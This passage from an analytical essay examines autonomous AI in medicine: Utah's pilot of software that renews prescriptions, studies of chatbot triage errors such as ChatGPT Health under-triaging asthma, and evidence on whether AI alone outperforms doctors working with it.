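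Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, was less hostile. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her commentary from March, in which she argued that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She credited the phased review and the limits on using patients' data. She objected that there was little evidence of how well the system performs, no plan for an independent evaluation, and no clear accountability for errors.

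Mello also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so easier renewals could mean fewer chances for preventive care. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times patients can renew before they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth, though a video call about blood pressure tablets may still not lead to a cancer screening.

### The case for easier renewals

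Patients who renew a prescription without AI do not always get a careful consultation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) describes ordinary practice, in which a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without asking the prescriber. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the wait for a first appointment can last weeks or months.

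The shortage may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035.

Going without medicine also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate of about 125,000 American deaths a year among people who don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, but he counts being unable to afford the medicine as friction, and a quicker renewal doesn't fix that. Other patients forget their tablets or decide to stop. The number of deaths that AI renewals could prevent is therefore much smaller than 125,000, and nobody has measured it.

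A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much evidence would be needed. Suppose that among 10,000 renewals, 500 go to people who would otherwise have run out, and that one in 100 of those people would have come to serious harm. The service would then prevent five serious harms, so it would do more good than damage only if its own mistakes seriously harmed fewer than five people in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 6,000 renewals with no such harm. The benefit could easily be real, but Phase One is too small to establish it.

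The balance also depends on who uses the service. Patients with no doctor gain the most from it, but those with a good doctor who would have ordered a blood test could get worse care.

### What the pharmacy record leaves out

Doctronic doesn't have to consult a patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a medicine, but not a kidney test result showing that the dose is unsafe. The memorandum's other examples of missing information are a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, and a hospital's decision to stop a medicine whose prescription is still listed as active. The chatbot asks about such things, but patients may not know or may forget.

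The office considered three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps and, if the patient declined both, to record the reason and continue. Option C would change nothing. According to the memorandum, Option A could exclude patients without a regular doctor, whom the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended Option B, arguing that Option A would add little safety, that many ordinary renewals rest on no better information, and that the pilot would produce valuable data.

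The worry about access is reasonable, though a patient with no earlier record could still use the free appointment in Option A. The claim that Option A would add little safety is weaker, because the list of medicines included some that need monitoring. The office argues that the list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, it proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, should have current laboratory values on file before a renewal. It also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It is also hard to see why a record should be optional when the safe use of some medicines depends on its contents.

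The memorandum sets out further restrictions:

- Flecainide, and by the same reasoning similar heart-rhythm drugs, should come off the list.
- Patients on the three drugs that raise bleeding risk should answer screening questions before each refill, with any worrying answer sending the case to a physician. They should also see a physician at about 90 days.
- The software should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and every quarter after that.

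These would be improvements, but they have gaps. The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, which also raises the risk of bleeding and was on the original list. It includes a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide, another diuretic on the list that can upset the balance of salts in the body.

The state appears to have adopted some of this. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two medicines, but Fierce Healthcare counts 191, one fewer than on the original list, which would fit a single removal. Neither article names a dropped medicine or says whether Option B, the screening questions or the compulsory physician visits have become binding.

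### Liability in the small print

The state kept patients' right to sue, but the memorandum quotes a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section of the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so a badly injured patient would presumably have been limited to $200.

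A court might have refused to enforce such terms, but they could still have discouraged patients from suing. They also seemed inconsistent with Doctronic's malpractice insurance, which, according to Becker's Hospital Review, held the software to the same standard as a physician. The maker of the autonomous eye test accepted liability for its software's performance, whereas Doctronic tried to disclaim such liability in its published terms.

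The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted, and it wanted the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship not to apply to renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement for which doctors are ordinarily liable. That principle is right, but the office reached it four months after the launch, and it could have made the changes a condition of the original agreement. Later reports on the pilot don't make clear whether Doctronic has changed its terms.

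Professional discipline is harder to replace. A doctor who renews dangerous prescriptions can lose their licence, but Doctronic's software has no licence, and the waiver protects a clinician whose only involvement in a renewal is having their name on it. The state's main sanction is to cancel the agreement, but it is unlikely to do so over one bad renewal because that would stop the service for everyone.

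### More companies, firmer conditions

Utah has extended the approach to other companies. One agreement, with Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes:

| Company | What the software may do |
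|---|---|
| August AI | Renew non-controlled maintenance medicines for stable adults |
| Nolla Health | Choose and prescribe acne treatments, including a patient's first |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems |

The state also signed master agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. These cover issues like data privacy and AI governance, so that the two health systems can test AI tools and report what they find. The agreements don't put software in charge of prescribing in those hospitals. KPCW reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the expansion.

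Nolla's software does more than Doctronic's because it also diagnoses the condition and chooses the treatment, using photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. The stakes are lower, though, because it can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 patients afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

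The conditions are also stricter. Besides reaching 95% agreement, Nolla must not miss any "hard stops", cases in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. By the rule of three, zero misses in the first 100 patients would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 3%, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner. The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

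### Limits set for one patient

UpDoc, an AI system that the FDA cleared in 2025, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes within limits chosen by a clinician. This gives it more freedom in one respect than Doctronic, which may not renew injectables such as insulin or change the dose of any drug. Too much insulin can be dangerous within hours.

But the clinician's judgement comes first. In a hypothetical case, a doctor might let the system raise a patient's dose by two units at a time, up to a maximum of 30. The doctor chose this limit for that patient, and it restricts the harm if the system makes a mistake. Doctronic's limits are a list and a set of questions that are the same for everyone. The doctor who first prescribed the medicine also made a judgement about the patient, but set no conditions for the software and doesn't have to take part in the renewal.

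The two products also reached patients by different routes. UpDoc went through federal review, while Doctronic regards its software as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Utah could borrow from UpDoc's design by letting prescribers write the conditions for automatic renewal when they first prescribe. A doctor could allow a year of renewals as long as the patient's blood pressure stays below a set level and a kidney test is no more than six months old. That would keep the judgement of someone who knows the patient without taking up the doctor's time at every renewal. It would do much less for adults in Utah who have no regular doctor to write the conditions.

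## Chatbots that tell patients how urgent their symptoms are

Utah signed an agreement before software took over part of a clinician's work, but no hospital or regulator makes such a decision when someone who is short of breath asks ChatGPT whether to go to hospital. A KFF poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, though that includes questions about insurance and healthy habits.

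Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage, a kind of false negative, is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the patient needs. Patients are free to ignore a chatbot's advice, but a patient who follows mistaken advice to stay at home does not see a clinician who might notice the error.

### The ChatGPT Health study

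OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said that one of its purposes was to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether a friend or relative had given an opinion ("it's nothing serious"). This produced 16 combinations and 960 responses. Three physicians on the team independently set the correct urgency, and they agreed closely. For half of the vignettes they accepted only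 one answer:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot under-triaged the patient, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 65% of its responses for patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged them, but it never sent them to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the chatbot tends to choose the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in the training data.

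All four emergency vignettes described either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test using cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but does badly when the danger depends on how an illness is developing.

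Some of the wrong advice came with an explanation that described the danger. One asthma response described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but recommended waiting for an appointment on the grounds that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Some ketoacidosis responses identified the condition but called it mild and advised outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. A nurse might have noticed that the advice didn't fit the explanation, but a patient who doesn't know what raised carbon dioxide means could not.

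Adding laboratory results reduced over-triage of the home-care cases from 95% to 34%. But all five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the chatbot had those results, and in one it described normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. One illness is weak evidence that laboratory results cause errors in other serious illnesses, but the possibility is worth testing because OpenAI now lets American users connect their medical records (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, July 2026).

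A relative's opinion also influenced the advice. In cases where the physicians accepted two answers, it raised the share of shifted responses from 3% to 13%, though most stayed within the accepted range. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important difference.

### Inconsistent suicide alerts

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings. The banner appeared for four of the 14 vignettes.

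For one 27-year-old who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when the same message also included normal blood results. Blood tests do not measure suicide risk. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

The chatbot still advised the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians accepted as reasonable. The banner is an extra safeguard, but it is hard to rely on because it appears and disappears for irrelevant reasons. Most of the criticism of the triage results doesn't apply to this finding, because nobody had to interpret an answer to tell whether the banner appeared.

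### How much the 52% can support

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the headline result rested on two illnesses, with asthma accounting for 28 of the 33 errors. Including the textbook emergencies, the chatbot under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses its users' emergencies, because the vignettes were not chosen to match those that people bring to it.

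The same referee pointed out that changing a patient's race or sex hardly affected the advice, so the researchers had run far fewer than 960 independent tests of the chatbot. Asking about one asthma attack 32 times shows how consistently the chatbot misjudges that case, but doesn't help estimate how often it misjudges other conditions, such as appendicitis.

Another referee thought that people in a true emergency would call an ambulance instead of asking a chatbot. That is probably right for a stroke, but it's less convincing for asthma that has been getting worse all evening. Somebody might well ask a chatbot in that sort of case, which is also where the chatbot did worst.

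OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people could use the chatbot at the time, and that it had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt required one of four answers, even if the chatbot would normally have asked a question first.

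The answer to a follow-up question can completely change the right advice. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. If they then mention weakness on one side of the body, they need an ambulance, but if they say they skipped lunch and soon felt better, they can stay at home.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their test was, if anything, too easy, since real patients give less complete information than a doctor's vignette. This is plausible but not certain, because a chatbot can ask for missing information, and in their ketoacidosis cases the chatbot made the errors when it was given more information.

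### Repeating the test with other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They used the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked the models to answer with either a letter or ordinary prose.

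| Wording and answer | All vignettes, acceptable advice | Four emergency vignettes, under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original, written answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice, letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's voice, written answer | 79% | 50% |

The last row damages OpenAI's defence less than it first appears to. The most natural format produced the most under-triage, but all of the written answers scored as under-triage in that row told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The original scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the scorers put same-day advice in the second category. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe.

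The answer format can also have the opposite effect. With a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) looked for the cause inside smaller models. Features associated with medical content were active while the models processed the patient's story, but not when they produced the letter.

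Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that claim after the larger test. They now say only that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format. That conclusion is fair, and it limits both OpenAI's defence and the original finding. Six out of ten written answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, but neither team let the conversation continue, and nobody has shown that follow-up questions would have caught the asthma attack.

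Tests of other models have given mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to high-risk respiratory cases, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three public models identified every urgent case but misclassified some less urgent ones. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half of the vignettes were emergencies, so sending every patient to hospital would have been right 50% of the time.

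OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it offers to free users, has become better at recognising when care is urgent. It asked physicians to write answers to health questions without AI, and a separate panel found that the model missed warning signs or referrals less often than the physicians did. The comparison covered 3,500 responses, but OpenAI ran it, and it did not measure what patients did after reading the answers.

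### Where the information gets lost

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios to act out. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they based that choice on. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

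| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose what to do about as well as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Most of them had used a search engine or gone directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

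The transcripts show roughly where information was lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, about 26 percentage points less often than when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also misread messages. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

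Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed themselves, 39% were correct, so they were barely better at choosing among the suggestions than if they had picked at random.

The models themselves were a large part of the problem in judging urgency. Even when given every detail, they chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time.

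The models were from 2024, and the participants were not ill or frightened. OpenAI says it has since addressed some of the concerns, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A newer model that asks better questions should draw out some of the information people leave out, but it may not help them recognise which of its suggestions matters. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who tests only with simulated patients could therefore miss most of the problem.

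This also affects the test that Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose as a remedy, in which the model may ask questions and receives answers scripted in advance. It would be a real improvement on testing the model with a single message, but it would leave out patients who forget to mention a symptom or ignore the advice.

### What the chatbot replaces

Whether a given rate of under-triage does harm depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. Among people having an emergency, let s be the share whom the chatbot tells to go to hospital, q the share who would have gone without it, and f the chance that a person follows its advice. With the chatbot, the share who go is:

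f × s + (1 − f) × q

This is greater than q only when s is greater than q, so the chatbot gets more of these people to hospital only if it recommends hospital to a larger share of them than would have gone anyway. Suppose it recommends hospital in 48 of every 100 emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in the vignettes, and everyone follows its advice. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Without the chatbot, the person would | Reach hospital without it | Reach hospital with it | Difference |
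|---|---|---|---|
| Phone a nurse | 85 | 48 | 37 fewer |
| Search the web | 50 | 48 | 2 fewer |
| Wait and hope | 20 | 48 | 28 more |

For the asthma vignettes, the chatbot was right in four of 32 responses. If patients followed its advice, fewer would go to hospital than without it, unless at least seven in eight would have stayed at home anyway.

Evidence on the first row is mixed. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and chatbots with physicians in a children's emergency department. Nurses agreed with the physicians on 53% of patients, ChatGPT 4o on 76% and Grok 3 on 47%, so a nurse would not necessarily have done better. But a hospital can measure a child's pulse and temperature before anyone decides how urgent the case is. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* reports that when triage in Sweden moved from telephone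 to text, nurses could no longer hear urgency in a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation. A nurse on the telephone might have heard the asthma. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, thinks clinicians are still better than AI at real-world triage.

The available randomised experiment compared chatbots with web search, and Bean and colleagues found no gain from the chatbots of 2024. A patient who switched from the NHS website to one of those chatbots would probably have chosen the same level of care and had a poorer idea of what was wrong.

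The case for chatbots is strongest for people who would otherwise get no advice. Fortune (2026) expected more Americans to turn to ChatGPT after health insurance subsidies expired and millions lost their cover. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". Even a mediocre chatbot could save lives in this group if people can act on its advice, but being told to see a doctor within two days is of little use to someone who can't pay for the visit.

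Some evidence from triage tools in primary care is reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies with under-triage rates of 2% to 17%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI, though such events are rare and hard to trace.

The ethical verdict therefore differs between users of the same chatbot. Wrongly telling someone to wait deprives them of care if they would otherwise have gone to hospital, but leaves them no worse off if they would never have gone. OpenAI can't justify the loss of that care just by pointing to other people who have no doctor. It could have the chatbot ask what the user plans to do, and require much stronger grounds before telling someone who is about to leave for hospital to stay at home. Some people would then make needless trips, but the earlier rule for setting thresholds justifies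 this if a missed emergency is many times worse.

ChatGPT Health currently seems to lean toward less urgent care. When the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. These choices weren't errors, but patients had no say in which way it leaned.

### What a disclaimer changes

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". A disclaimer like this can be useful because it may lead a cautious user to get a second opinion and may affect how the law classifies the product. It also has some basis, since a chatbot can't examine anyone.

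But it doesn't help the user judge which answers to doubt, since it applies equally to good advice about a stroke and bad advice about asthma. The chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence in every case.

A disclaimer also makes the patient responsible for checking the chatbot's answer, but people ask how urgent their symptoms are because they can't judge it themselves. OpenAI introduced the product as a way to learn how urgently to see a clinician, which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. If the company expects people to ask that question, a general warning doesn't relieve it of the duty to find out how often the answer is wrong.

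A specific instruction, such as "Go to hospital now if your inhaler stops helping within four hours", is more useful than a general warning because it gives the patient something to check. Many of the written answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected contained advice of this kind. An experiment like Bean's could test whether frightened people notice and follow it. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted outside testing on emergencies before such tools reached the wider public. OpenAI opened its health feature to users across the United States in July, a month after publishing favourable results from its own tests.

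## Whether the more accurate machine should decide

For a patient with no doctor, even a mediocre chatbot may be an improvement. The harder question is who should decide when a competent doctor is available but the software makes fewer mistakes. Some writers now argue that the software should then decide alone, because a doctor who can overrule it will make the results worse. Psychologists have disagreed about a version of this question since the 1950s.

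### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by clinicians weighing the facts about a person in their heads with predictions made by a clerk putting those facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, on questions such as who would break parole, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

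Meehl accepted that people should overrule a formula in exceptional cases. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so a sensible person ignores its prediction. The example is persuasive because the new fact is almost decisive and the formula could not have used it. A doctor's feeling that a patient is somehow different meets neither condition. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who may overrule a formula tend to see too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

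Large language models can use far more facts than Meehl's formulas could. If someone has typed the broken leg into the notes, the model can take it into account. But it can't use facts that nobody recorded, such as a patient's grey colour, or facts in records it can't open, such as the kidney tests that Utah's renewal software may not have access to.

### Four systems against doctors

Researchers have recently compared doctors with OpenAI's o1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and with three systems built for medicine: Dresden University of Technology's MIRA, Google's AMIE and Microsoft's MAI-DxO.

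| System | Information it received | Patients | Effect on real care |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Text from the hospital record | 76 emergency patients, after the event | None |
| MIRA | A simulated record system and chat with a program playing the patient | Past emergency cases | None |
| AMIE | Conversation, clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs | Actors | None in the comparison with doctors |
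| MAI-DxO | Answers to its questions and results of tests it ordered | Difficult written cases | None |

The o1 comparison is the closest to ordinary practice. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of patients at a Boston hospital. At three stages of each patient's care, o1 and two internal medicine doctors read the same text and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or a very close one.

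| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two doctors diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients. Two other doctors scored the lists of diagnoses without being told who or what had written them, and they could rarely tell.

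The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* reports that the records included a nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis at triage, and that by admission they also included the treating doctors' examinations and assessments. The two doctors compared with o1 had the same text, so the comparison was fair, but it measured second opinions based on other clinicians' work, not how o1 would do if nobody had examined the patient. Every patient in the sample was also ill enough to be admitted, so the study doesn't show how often o1 would raise a false alarm about someone who could go home.

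Brodeur and colleagues dropped the word "superhuman" from the published title. They describe the emergency comparison as a proof of concept, since emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. In a separate test on teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

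Besides suggesting diagnoses, MIRA can order tests from more than 85,000 options, and it questions a program whose answers match the patient's documented history, according to Nature Asia. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly and physicians 78.1%, a difference of about 30 patients. According to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which tests a rival system, only four physicians took part, and each worked on a separate share of the cases. A different four might have done noticeably better or worse. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist, told Science Media Centre Spain that MIRA and AMIE are research developments, not systems used in hospitals.

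Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended AMIE from single diagnoses to care over several visits. Google reports that specialists compared it with 21 primary care doctors without knowing which was which. AMIE matched the doctors on overall management and scored higher on precision and on following guidelines. Real patients at a primary care clinic have also used AMIE, describing urgent concerns by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the doctors', although AMIE had no access to the patients' records. The study showed that such conversations are feasible but didn't test whether patients recovered better.

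MAI-DxO, which refines its diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, had the largest lead. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that it was about four times as accurate as experienced physicians, at lower cost. But the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, so the fourfold gap overstates the difference a patient would see.

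### When a doctor lowers the score

Much of the doubt about doctors supervising AI comes from an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those who couldn't had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

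The result doesn't show that a doctor's review makes AI worse, because the physicians solved the cases themselves with GPT-4 as a reference, rather than checking a finished answer. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Six cases are too few to settle much. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same cases to the early version of o1, it scored 97%, but its lead over the physicians narrowly missed statistical significance.

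In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from results like these that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together. They apply this to five tasks that need no physical contact: gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease.

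Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence cited by Emanuel and colleagues. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved on the people's results when they were better than the AI, but worsened the AI's results when it was better than them. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the worse results to deskilling and algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Doctors can therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice through automation bias, and both tendencies make the doctor and AI together less accurate.

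Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where programs playing alone had surpassed teams of people and programs by 2017. Chess is a poor model for medicine in one respect, because a chess program has complete information about the position, whereas a medical program may lack a relevant fact about the patient, such as a broken leg.

Emanuel and colleagues' best evidence from real care is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. The patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting one dose is a much narrower task than diagnosis, though, and nearly all the other evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge.

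Their selection of evidence is less convincing. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because nearly all the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they cite GPT-4's 92% score from 2023. They also make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI still work best together, although radiology has some of the strongest trials in real care, including MASAI. Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

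*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It re-analyses all 74 of the underlying studies and argues that the pessimistic average reflects experiments that paid too little attention to whether people could learn. A volunteer who never hears the answers can't improve, but a doctor who finds out each week which overrides were mistakes might.

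An analysis of 52 clinical studies, described in the Hindustan Times article, is more useful because it covers only medicine. It found that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. This gives hospitals a reason to provide AI to doctors who don't have it, but no general reason to prefer a team over AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians working with language models did not always beat the models alone, but they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

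### Better diagnoses in Kenya

Few of these studies followed patients to see whether they got better, but a trial in Kenya did. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The tool, which runs on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

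The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool. Experts then reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the officer had the tool, and treatment plans improved by about as much. An earlier study of the tool at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

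But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Replying to the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites the trial and argues that health care has repeatedly mistaken doing better on measurable steps for giving better care, and that the tool improved the process without affecting the outcome.

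His general point is right, but "without affecting" is too strong. The confidence interval runs from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Failure was also rare. Most people who visit a clinic with a fever or a cough get better even if the diagnosis is slightly wrong, so better diagnoses can improve few outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues note that measuring a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

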